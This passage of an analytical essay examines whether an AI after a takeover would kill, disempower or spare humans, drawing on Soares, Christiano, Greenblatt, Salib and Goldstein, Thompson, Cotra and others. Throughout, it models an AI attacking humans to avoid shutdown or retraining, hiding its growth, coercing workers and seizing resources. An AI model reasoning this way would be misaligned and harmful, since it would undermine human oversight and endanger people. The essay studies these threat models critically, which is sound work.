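One planet seems too low a figure, though. A patient AI that lost a month by working around humans would give up about a quarter of a galaxy, so an offer of ten planets wouldn't be enough. The simulators would have to offer galaxies, which they could do if they controlled billions of them.

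Matolcsi reports and answers several objections from Soares. One is that humans may succeed too rarely to offer much in trade. Soares imagines that we need 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, to go our way. In the many-worlds picture of physics he uses, worlds where humans fail would then outnumber worlds where they succeed by about 4 × 10²² to one. With 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, humans in each successful world could offer only about a twentieth of a star for each failed world. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are nearly that bad. He adds that we could calculate the odds from 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled.

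Soares also doubts that the survivors could guess what an unknown AI wanted, or that they would choose to use their resources this way. Matolcsi replies that simulators can offer the AI planets to use as it likes. He adds that a few willing people would be enough, and promises to be one of them.

Another problem is familiar from Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. Different simulators might reward different things, just as different gods might. Matolcsi thinks that humanity's descendants would have better reason than most to simulate this moment in history, which is plausible. But the plan also needs the AI to bind itself permanently before it is clever enough to check whether the world is real, and an AI that thought the idea too speculative would not change its behavior.

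### Cooperation without contact

Matolcsi's plan is an example of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. Humans who succeed reward AIs in their simulations, and AIs in worlds where humans failed spare people because they expect such rewards.

Evidential cooperation is a looser version that needs no simulation. If the universe contains many distant agents who reason much as the AI does, the AI can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. If it gives a little weight to what other civilisations value, it can expect those agents to give a little weight to what it values. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to evolved civilisations. Soares says it has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

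Habryka finds the argument from trade stronger than the argument from kindness, but somewhat circular. Humans have something to offer only if they have some chance of keeping control of their future, which means some chance of solving alignment. Greenblatt suggests that aliens who had solved alignment could trade on our behalf. He also gives trade more weight than kindness, but says it works only on an AI that takes at least some of these considerations seriously.

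### Where slight concern fails

Greenblatt gives three conditions under which an AI that did care slightly would still let humans die in its industrial expansion:

- The AI is impatient, so that even a short delay costs it a lot by its own standards.
- Several AIs are in an industrial race that they can't coordinate to stop, and any AI that protected humans would lose a substantial share of its resources.
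- The AI never gets around to acting on such a small priority.

An AI could be very patient by human standards and still count as impatient in Greenblatt's argument. His threshold is that a month's delay would reduce the value the AI gets by much more than one part in a million. The reduction would reach one part in a million if the AI valued things only about 0.001% less for each year it had to wait. People who save for retirement are far less patient than that. Greenblatt points out that a very impatient AI would be less interested in taking over and more interested in making deals with humans. That makes a takeover less likely, but it does little for people once one has happened.

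When AIs are racing one another, a delay that would hardly matter if they all accepted it can make a single AI fall behind. Slight concern for humans might then be too weak even if every AI had it, unless they could agree to slow down together.

Human organisations often fail to meet the last condition. Greenblatt remarks that they almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities unrelated to their main work, partly because arranging anything takes effort. He thinks an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion might do better. A reader suggested that the problem would be worse for plans with many steps, because the AI could change its mind at each one. An AI with a 90% chance of keeping to the plan at each step would complete fifty steps about once in 200 attempts. A competent AI would presumably be more reliable, but sheltering eight billion people would take a great many steps.

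These conditions apply to people who die as a by-product of industry. Greenblatt doesn't expect slight concern to save many people if killing them would make the takeover more likely to succeed. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for humans might not accept even a small extra risk of losing everything.

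## Whether an AI would remove humans as a threat

Humans could be a threat to an AI even if the two needed none of the same resources, because humans could shut it down, retrain it to pursue something else, or build another AI to compete with it. Each of these would interfere with almost any goal the AI might have. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has only one reason to act against its owner, which is that it can't fetch the coffee if the owner switches it off.

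### A second superintelligence

An AI that had escaped human control would have little to fear from an off switch, but the people who built it could build another superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that this gives an AI a reason to get rid of humans even if it needs nothing of theirs. Humanity alone might stand no chance against the first superintelligence, but a second one could be a real threat to it. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than securing all the AI's infrastructure against an unknown rival, or monitoring people who were trying to avoid detection.

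The possibility that humans might build a rival superintelligence is a good answer to anyone who thinks they would be too weak to worry about. But a reader objected that a superintelligence would be far better than humans at building superintelligences. By the time humans had finished a rival, the reader argued, the AI would have improved itself or produced successors, and its main worry would be whether those successors shared its goals. Another reader replied that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The first reader conceded that a human-built rival might matter if intelligence had a ceiling not far above the human level, because a late starter could then catch up.

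The AI could also take away the means of building a rival. One reader pointed out that it could seize all the GPUs, the specialised chips that AI systems run on, without killing their owners. This seems to me the main weakness in Soares's argument. Building a superintelligence takes chip factories, data centres and a lot of electricity, and these are much easier to find and control than eight billion people.

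Watching everyone might not take much either. Another commenter estimated that several superintelligent AI guards for every person would need little energy compared with the person's own body. If the guards used as much as the body does, they would need 800 gigawatts in total. That is two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, but 4% of the energy humanity uses now. An AI with a Dyson sphere would hardly notice the expense, while one that still depended on the existing power grid might. (Nobody knows how much power a superintelligent guard would really need.)

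### Why neither side can promise peace

War usually leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made beforehand. One explanation for why rational opponents still fight is the commitment problem. They cannot rely on a deal if one side will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who described in 1995 how a shift in power can lead to war. The stronger side, if it is losing its lead, expects to make large concessions later, so it attacks while it still has the advantage.

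Suppose humans and an AI are dividing something worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting a war. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war today, but by next year the AI will have grown and their chance will be 30%. War today is worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the humans and 20 − 10 = 10 to the AI, so both would prefer to split the prize 75 to 25. But next year the AI could expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and would accept no less, which would leave the humans with at most 40. The AI can promise now not to ask for more, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. The humans therefore do better by attacking today. An AI that expects this attack has a reason to strike first, or to hide how fast it is growing.

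Humans would find it just as hard to make a believable promise. A company might sincerely promise an AI never to delete it, but new managers or a government order could later cause the company to break that promise.

### Salib and Goldstein's model

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, model the conflict as a game in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that keeps the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI would count as a human attack. Salib and Goldstein assume that either side would attack with full force, because a partly defeated opponent could regroup and hit back.

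| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would gain from a binding agreement not to attack, but no court could enforce one, because the losing side would be unable to sue.

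Only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. Salib and Goldstein get this order from four assumptions: a successful attacker can use the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of what both sides want, attacking is better than having to defend, and a war in which both attack is the most destructive.

The humans' payoffs seem realistic for an AI company. Software firms routinely replace their products, and a misaligned AI uses computers that a better-behaved one could use. The company would also get most of the benefit of shutting the AI down, while the risk of retaliation would fall on everyone the AI expected to take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein add that threats of punishment would not deter the AI, since it already expects humans to treat it as badly as they can.

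The AI's payoff of 5,000 is harder to reconcile with the non-competition argument, because it comes from taking resources that humans would have used. Suppose the AI wants nothing humans have. Attacking peaceful humans might then get it only 2,500, less than the 3,000 it gets from peace, so it would leave them alone if it could count on them to do the same. But it can't, because the company still wants its computers back and shutting the AI down is still the humans' best move. The AI then gets 1,000 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't, so it attacks solely to protect itself.

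If humans also had nothing to gain from a one-sided attack, peace would last as long as each side trusted the other enough. If such an attack were worth 2,500 to either side instead of 5,000, the AI would attack only if it thought the chance of a human attack was above one in three. This is an assurance game, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might resemble one. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to resolve.

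### Changing the payoffs with legal rights

Salib and Goldstein first consider a law that would stop humans from needlessly deleting or reprogramming AIs but let them keep the AIs at work. In their example, an AI that obeys then gets 1,500 instead of the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and the humans get 3,500 instead of the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But the example works only because a one-sided attack yields as much as 5,000, which the law divides between the two sides. That total must exceed 4,000, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and the humans need more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999, no law of this kind can prevent conflict. The AI would also know that humans could repeal the law when it became burdensome.

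Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could then make billions of small bargains that courts can enforce. For example, an AI might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each bargain would leave both sides a little better off, and the expected value of future bargains would eventually exceed what either side could seize by attacking. This assumes that humans would still have something an AI wanted to buy.

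AIs could use these rights to gain power. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely to make AIs dangerous than it seems, and that where the rights make any difference, they should do more good than harm. I'm less sure, because of the commitment problem. An AI could obey the law while it was weak, grow rich by trading, and break the law once no court could punish it. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to shut it down early, and trade would have sped up the shift in power they feared. Salib and Goldstein answer that bargains avoid this trap because both sides gain from them, but that is true only while the AI values future trade more than everything it could take.

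Treating all humans as one player and all AIs as another is also a large simplification. Salib and Goldstein defend it for AIs by noting that millions of copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker. Humans are less united, and an AI might get what it wanted by siding with some of them against the others.

The proposal covers AIs of moderate power, which Salib and Goldstein define as roughly human-level with a wide margin in both directions. Humans can switch off a weaker system. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them, so the law could do little to restrain it.

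### How the danger depends on the AI's strength

An AI has a reason to remove humans as a threat only if it is less likely to fail when it attacks them than when it leaves them alone. The invented numbers below show how that comparison could change as the AI gets stronger.

| AI's strength | Chance that humans stop it if it leaves them alone | Chance that it fails if it attacks | Effect of attacking on its chance of success |
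|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 99% | 49 points lower |
| Middling | 50% | 30% | 20 points higher |
| Vastly stronger than humans | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | Less than a billionth higher |

The weak AI does best by behaving well, or by pretending to. The middling AI is in the most dangerous position, because humans can still stop it and it has a fair chance of stopping them. Humans pose almost no threat to the strongest AI. Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on protecting itself from humans, and that this would leave much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it. A completely indifferent AI might still kill people to remove that remaining risk, if killing them took less effort than guarding against them. But even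 a slight concern for humans could outweigh so weak a reason.

Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt both think weaker AIs might kill more people in taking over. Christiano suggests that a weak AI might threaten humans to make them back down and then carry out its threats, or might have no reliable way to make them harmless except by killing them. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects that less powerful AIs would have more trouble making victory nearly certain without killing more people. He adds that an AI might take over without becoming completely dominant and then kill most people to keep power. If there were many rogue AIs, failed takeover attempts could also kill large numbers of people before one succeeded.

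A weaker AI also has more reason to be careful with people. It could lose a war against them, or win one that destroyed the power stations it ran on. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. An AI that couldn't yet run factories and power grids without human workers would need many such allies. But they would be safe only while the AI needed them, and people who opposed it would not be protected.

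The intuition that a more intelligent AI would be safer holds for an AI so far ahead that nothing humans do could matter to it. But going from weak to middling ability makes an AI more dangerous, because an attack becomes worthwhile, and an AI whose abilities grew gradually would have to pass through that middle range. A clever AI might wait, since it could take over later with less risk and perhaps less killing. But waiting makes sense only if it expects to last that long, and companies replace their models often. An AI that expected a successor with different goals within months might have to act while still fairly weak, or not at all.

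An AI's strength here is relative to human defences. Better safeguards would turn some middling AIs into weak ones, which have no reason to attack, but could also turn some very strong AIs into middling ones, which have more reason to kill. A takeover could therefore be bloodier if human defences threatened the AI but failed to stop it. I think this is a poor argument against safeguards, because a vastly stronger AI would still leave humans powerless, and its industry might kill them anyway.

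### Disabling people, killing most of them and killing everyone

Salib and Goldstein define an attack broadly enough to include disempowering humans as well as destroying them, so their model doesn't predict which an AI would choose. To end the threat, the AI only has to make people unable to shut it down, retrain it or build a rival. If it could do this by controlling people's computers and chip factories, it would gain little more by killing them.

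An AI that tried only to disarm humans could still cause billions of deaths. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that destroying human technology would be easier than killing everyone, because eight billion people without technology couldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. The same reader admitted that most people depend on global supply chains to stay alive, so the majority might be no better off than if the AI had set out to kill them.

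An AI would have much less reason to kill the last survivors. The threat comes from organised research and industry, which would collapse long before the last person died. After that, each further death would make the AI hardly any safer, and the remaining people would be harder to find. Survivors might rebuild over the centuries, but the AI would probably be far stronger by then, and a few scattered settlements would be easier to watch than eight billion people. An indifferent AI that planned for the very distant future might still kill them, since it would have plenty of time and even a minute risk would matter to it.

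Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research separate deaths in an AI takeover from deaths caused by the industrial expansion that follows, though he calls the whole topic very speculative. Setting aside cases where industrial expansion kills everyone, he guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. Counting every cause, he expects an AI takeover to kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. If he is roughly right, the takeover itself would cause a large share of the deaths, but industrial expansion would be more likely to cause extinction.

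## Whether trade would give an AI a reason to keep humans

An AI that killed humans would lose whatever they could have produced for it. If trade with them were worth more than their land and energy, even a completely indifferent AI would do better to keep them alive. Some people think the economic theorem of comparative advantage guarantees this.

### Comparative advantage

A party has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. Economists credit David Ricardo with the theorem that two parties can both gain if each specialises in goods where it has this advantage and they trade, even if one is better at making everything.

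Suppose an AI wants only copper, and a person wants only to eat. Each can spend the day producing copper or making meals.

| | Copper in a day | Or meals in a day | Copper given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's machine | 100 kg | 100 | 1 kg |
| Person | 10 kg | 2 | 5 kg |

Without trade, the AI gets 100 kg of copper and the person gets 2 meals. If the AI offers 5 meals for 10 kg of copper, the person can spend the day on copper and eat 5 meals instead of 2. The machine makes 5 meals and 95 kg of copper, and the person's 10 kg brings the AI's total to 105 kg. Both sides gain, although the machine is ten times better at producing copper and fifty times better at cooking.

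Yudkowsky accepts the theorem and works through a similar example with hot dogs and buns. But he points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone can keep working, which requires food, land and energy.

Suppose the person's land and the power he uses would let the AI run a fifth of another machine, producing 20 kg of copper a day. The AI would have 120 kg if it removed him and only 105 kg if it traded with him. The AI could drive a harder bargain, but it could never gain more than 8 kg a day from trade, because the person can make 2 meals for himself and won't sell his copper for fewer.

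Taking his land would also cost the AI something. If *g* and *c* again stand for the gain from taking resources and the cost of taking them, and *v* for the gain from trade, an indifferent AI keeps trading only if:

v > g − c

If *v* is 8 and *g* is 20, the cost *c* would have to exceed 12 kg a day. But the AI bears the cost of seizing the land only once and keeps the land for good, so *c* could be close to zero for a patient AI that is much stronger than humans.

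Better technology can make things worse for the person. If the AI becomes ten times better at both jobs, it still has to give up 1 kg of copper to make a meal, so the most it can gain by trading with him is still 8 kg. But his land and power would now yield 200 kg.

Yudkowsky extends his comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 to trade, arguing that buying sunlight from a superintelligence would be like getting that money by selling Arnault an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault values the cookie at more than $77, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Humans would have to turn the Earth's sunlight into something worth more to a superintelligence than anything it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

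People would have to produce much less to be worth keeping if the AI only had to shelter them than if it had to keep a planet habitable. A person who used 10 kilowatts in a sealed building would have to produce more than the AI could with the same power and space. That amount would keep rising if the AI kept improving its machines.

### Wages that do not cover food

The same problem can arise in an ordinary market, without any theft. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett considers an economy in which AI can replace human workers in every job. He uses a standard formula for total output:

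Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × W^(1 − a − b)

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents measure how much each input matters. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker adds. Since AIs can do any job, adding them has the same effect on wages as adding human workers.

If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *n* while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of n^(a+b−1). If *a* and *b* add up to 0.8, hundredfold growth cuts the wage to 40% of its original level and raises the rent on land 40-fold. Humans need that land to grow food. Technology would have to become 2.5 times as productive to keep wages level.

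Barnett thinks technology could easily do this at first, and wages may well rise for many years. He expects them to fall later, because innovation has physical limits and an AI may need less energy than a human to do the same work. He puts the chance of wages falling below what people need to survive at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

Comparative advantage holds throughout this scenario. People can always find something to sell, but they may not earn enough from it to buy the food they need. Those who own land could live very well on the rent if everyone respects their ownership, but an AI that can do as it wishes doesn't have to respect it.

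### Horses

Machines took over the work of horses within living memory. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, a drop of nearly 90%. The decline came sooner away from farms, where the number of horses fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

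Farmers replaced horses partly because of the land needed to feed them. Each farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Feeding horses and mules took 93 million acres in 1915 but only 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the rest to grow food and fibre for people. A farmer who replaced a horse with a tractor gained the use of the three acres that had fed it as well as the tractor's work, so *g* in the inequality above was large.

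The change still took about forty years. In 1940, roughly four-fifths of the farms with tractors also had horses or mules, since tractors suited some jobs and animals suited others. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that the remaining work animals were most numerous in the South, where labour was cheap and a tractor often wasn't worth buying for a small cotton or tobacco farm. But about two-thirds of the American farms that used work animals in 1956 used them for fewer than ten days that year.

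Many of the animals that farmers no longer needed were slaughtered. From 1948 to 1958, the number that federally inspected plants turned into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, was about 40% of the number that disappeared from farms.

Horses survived because people like them. Olmstead and Rhode cite a 1999 survey that counted 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States. Their owners kept almost all of them for recreation.

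Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on their book's website, that humans could survive a superintelligence only if they stayed useful to it or it cared about them. They don't think humans could stay useful, because the AI could get more from the same matter and energy by arranging it differently. They add that even fewer horses would remain if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate.

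The figures support the claim that a worker can lose its economic protection quickly and that affection can save some of those who remain. But farmers owned their horses and decided how many to breed, which made it easy to reduce the population. Horses also couldn't own land, bargain or learn another trade. Humans can do all three, and in an economy governed by law these abilities might keep people alive long after machines had taken most jobs. They offer much less protection against an AI that can seize the land. Learning another trade helps only if people can still do something at a lower cost than a machine, including the cost of the land and energy they need to live.

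### Why people do not trade with ants

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants' weakness doesn't explain why we don't trade with them. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often make the comparison with ants, usually meaning that ants are so weak that we can take whatever they have. Grace argues that ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops and carrying glue into cracks, and that we can't get most of this work by force. Force would only let us kill the ants and take their dirt and a few crumbs.

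She estimates what hiring ants would cost. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, so she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She uses the time meat ants take to strip a small animal's carcass to calculate that a colony can move about 70 grams a day, which she guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

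Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what to do or promise them something in return. Both sides would gain if we could give the ants in a kitchen even a simple message, such as an offer of a plate of honey in the garden if they leave. An AI could talk to humans, so this obstacle to trade wouldn't apply.

This is a good answer to the claim that weakness alone rules out trade, but it gives less reason to think humans would have something to sell. Ants can do things that people can't, but Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually. She thinks humans might then be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if we could talk to them. She doubts this will happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and thinks people may keep some niche uses for a while.

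Humans could still offer to get out of the way, as the ants might. But an indifferent AI would give them no more in return than the resources it would need to remove them by force. The humans would also need somewhere else to live that the AI didn't want.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in reply to Grace, Nate Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that worked without payment. He thinks humans have kept cows for a similar reason, because we don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows might collapse.

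The argument doesn't depend on the part about atoms, which is unconvincing because an AI could build drones out of almost anything. If a drone can do a person's work using less land and power, the AI gains by giving the person's land and power to the drone. A commenter objected that Soares had left out the value of humans for trade and science. An AI might well want to study the species that built it, but it could do that with a small number of people, or perhaps with good records.

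### Thompson's models of trade and theft

Economists have long studied why strong rulers don't take everything from weak subjects. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies their work to AI. He describes four situations in which a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants something that humans own, such as zinc for making paperclips.

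In the most favourable situation for humans, they are strong enough to punish theft. The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and humans then choose whether to punish theft. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather buy the zinc than steal it and be punished. Humans punish theft only if doing so harms them less than tolerating it. If it does, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc, which is the best possible result for humans. Otherwise, the AI steals the zinc and humans bear the loss.

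Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI can avoid this by taking a moderate amount each year. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* the smaller amount it gets in each later year, and *T* the yearly amount if it shows restraint. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Restraint is the better policy if:

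T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. When *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the AI shows restraint if δ is at least two-thirds. Humans lose some zinc every year but keep enough to make staying worthwhile.

If there is no rival to flee to, humans have no choices left in the model. The AI still has a reason not to take everything, because people who expect to lose everything will produce less. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce. By the same inequality, a patient AI taxes people and leaves them enough to keep working, while an impatient one takes everything at once and gets little afterwards. Thompson notes that the AI might also enslave people, and that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output.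 Humans would then survive, but with no control over their future.

Finally, Thompson considers a powerful AI that gets only one chance to take anything and so has no lasting stake in what humans produce. The AI would steal any surplus, so humans produce only enough to live on, which isn't worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc must pay for it in advance. If it is patient enough to wait for delivery, it does so and humans hand over the zinc. Otherwise it ignores them and they live at subsistence level. Thompson calls the one-chance scenario the bleakest case, but by his own payoffs humans do better when the AI pays in advance than when a patient AI taxes them.

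He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't impose credible punishment, humans can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan. He also warns that developers who try to make AI safer by giving it short-term goals could make it more predatory.

An AI that can do as it wishes already meets the condition on punishment, and humans may have nowhere to go, which leaves only the AI's patience to protect them. But none of the models includes the option of taking over the zinc mine and running it with the AI's own machines. Adding this option can reverse the effect of patience. Suppose the AI can pay 100 now to clear people off the land and build machines that yield 50 a year from next year, with the other numbers unchanged.

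| Policy | Total value if δ = 0.7 | Total value if δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax humans every year | 133 | 800 |
| Take everything they produce | 123 | 290 |
| Replace them with machines | 17 | 850 |

An AI that cares enough about the distant future replaces people instead of taxing them, because replacement is an investment whose benefits come later.

Thompson suggests that the AI might gain by leaving zinc mining to humans instead of replacing them, if its thinking were valuable enough for designing nanomachines or solving problems in interstellar engineering. This is comparative advantage again, and it leaves out the land and energy that people use. The AI could also build simple mining machines that needed very little of its thinking.

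Thompson suggests that even if an AI needs nothing from humans, they might bribe it to limit the damage it does. He argues that the greater the damage, the more reason they have to find a way to bribe it. But however strong their reason, they can't bribe an AI if they have nothing it wants. The proposal to prevent conflict by giving AIs legal rights has the same weakness.

### How long AI will need human workers

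Human labour offers better protection while AI can't run without it. Today people run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines. If they all died, AI systems would stop working, so an AI that needed to keep running to achieve its goal would fail if it killed everyone.

Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation organisation METR, described the end of this dependence in January 2026. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need robots to maintain the power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. It would also have to cope with unplanned events, such as a geomagnetic storm. RAND, a research organisation, similarly treats an AI's ability to survive without humans as a condition for causing human extinction.

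Dependence on people doesn't prevent a takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems might gain firm control of the world while they still needed people for important physical work. They could manipulate or force some people into building what the systems needed to become self-sufficient. An AI that would achieve its goal before the power failed might not care about surviving.

Dependence would not protect everyone either. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in Asterisk magazine, Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of humanity. Counting everyone who feeds, houses and treats those workers could make the number much higher, but would probably still leave out billions of people. Cotra worries about the number falling into the thousands, because an AI could then get by with a few people who had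 been coerced or had willingly joined it.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robots. Lee argues that humanoid robots lack the touch and dexterity of human hands and break down too often. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a good prototype to a hundred million or more cheap, repairable robots. Cotra thinks poor software holds robots back more than poor bodies do, and that better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots.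 If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would pass a total of 100 million in the fourteenth year, assuming none wore out. Cotra also thinks AI might not need so many robots if it invented tiny machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do.

Another obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies can make money by training AI to do these workers' jobs, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

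Commercial pressure makes it hard to count on AI needing human workers for long. If companies were already paying to automate chip factories and power stations, an AI wouldn't have to plot to replace the people who work there. Lee thinks the savings from automation may be smaller than Cotra expects, and that machines will do 95–99% of many jobs while people do the rest. He also thinks that, if people were willing to obey it, an AI could run a whole society through workers wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra would like someone to track how many people AI needs at each stage of its supply chain.

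## How competition between AIs could crowd humans out

An AI that no longer needed human workers might still have rival AIs. For a patient AI with no rivals and access to space, sparing humans would probably use up less than a billionth of its resources. An AI with rivals could lose much more, because they may permanently take whatever it gives up. Competition between AIs for the land and energy that humans need is enough to endanger humans, even if the AIs aren't competing with humans.

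### One AI or several

Paul Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. In his comments on Nate Soares's essay, he argues that AIs as a group gain almost nothing in the long run by expanding a couple of days faster, but a single AI can use those days to take a much larger share from the others. AIs at war might also seize resources from humans because they need them to win. He thinks an AI that is completely indifferent to humans could also kill everyone for resources, but he considers this less likely.

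Soares replied that he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects he and Christiano disagree about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. If the first superintelligence could shut out every competitor within days, there would be no race, and human survival would depend on that AI's goals. If several AIs reached similar abilities at about the same time, each would be under pressure not to fall behind. Several companies now build AI systems of broadly similar ability, so a race looks plausible at the start, but this is weaker evidence about whether the leader would pull away once AIs were improving themselves.

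One AI's restraint is also less likely to save anyone when there are several AIs. Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, considers AIs that don't want rapid industrial growth, perhaps because they dislike change. If only some AIs felt this way, the others would expand anyway unless the reluctant ones made a deal with them or fought them.

### A growth race between two AIs

Suppose two AIs start with equal capital, meaning factories, power stations and computers. One doubles its capital every month. The other protects the human habitat, which makes its growth rate 5% lower, so each doubling takes it about a day and a half longer. After *t* months, the first has multiplied its capital by 2^t and the second by 2^(0.95t). The careful AI's share of the total is therefore:

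share = 1 / (1 + 2^(0.05t))

| Time | Careful AI's share |
|---|---|
| Start | 50% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 30% |
| 5 years | 11% |

The five-year figure can't be taken literally. An AI that started with as much energy as humanity uses now would need the Sun's entire output after about 44 doublings, and by then the careful AI's share would be 18%. The number of doublings before resources run out matters more than the number of years.

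A single delay would also set an AI back far more in this race than if it had no rival. A lone AI that waited a month would lose about one part in 60 billion of the resources it could eventually reach. In the race, an AI that stopped for a month would have half as much capital as its rival from then on, and its share would fall from a half to a third. If it stopped for two days, its share would fall by about one percentage point. That is a lot to give up for the sake of humans, but it is less than the "much larger share" Christiano has in mind. A two-day stop would lose it that much only if growth were far faster or the AIs were in a fight that a slight lead could decide.

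The careful AI might not protect the habitat, since its rival's factories could overheat the planet anyway. It would do better to put people in shelters, because shelters need a fixed amount of power, which becomes a smaller share of the AI's total as the AI grows. At 10 kilowatts each, eight billion people would need about four times the energy humanity uses now. An AI that started with humanity's present energy use couldn't supply that much at first. After ten doublings, the shelters would take only 0.4% of its power, and after another doubling a month later, 0.2%. The AI's rivals would still have to leave the shelters alone.

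An enforceable agreement would remove the competitive loss. If both AIs accepted the slower rate, each would keep half the total, and their 44 doublings would take a little over two months longer. A patient AI would lose about one part in 26 billion of its eventual resources to this delay.

But each AI would be tempted to cheat, since one that went back to full speed would have 60% of the total after a year. The agreement would work only if the AIs could detect and punish cheating before the cheat's lead grew too large. Factories and their waste heat are hard to hide, so this kind of cheating may be easier to police than secret weapons. The AIs would also need a reason to include humans in the agreement, because two AIs that were completely indifferent to humans could agree not to fight each other and still divide up all the farmland.

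### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

Competition among many AIs starts to resemble natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection would favour selfish AIs even if nobody set out to build them. Suppose AIs differ in how many resources they devote to humans, new AIs resemble the ones before them, and those that devote nothing to humans leave more successors. The resources devoted to humans will then tend to decline over generations, even if no AI decides to reduce them.

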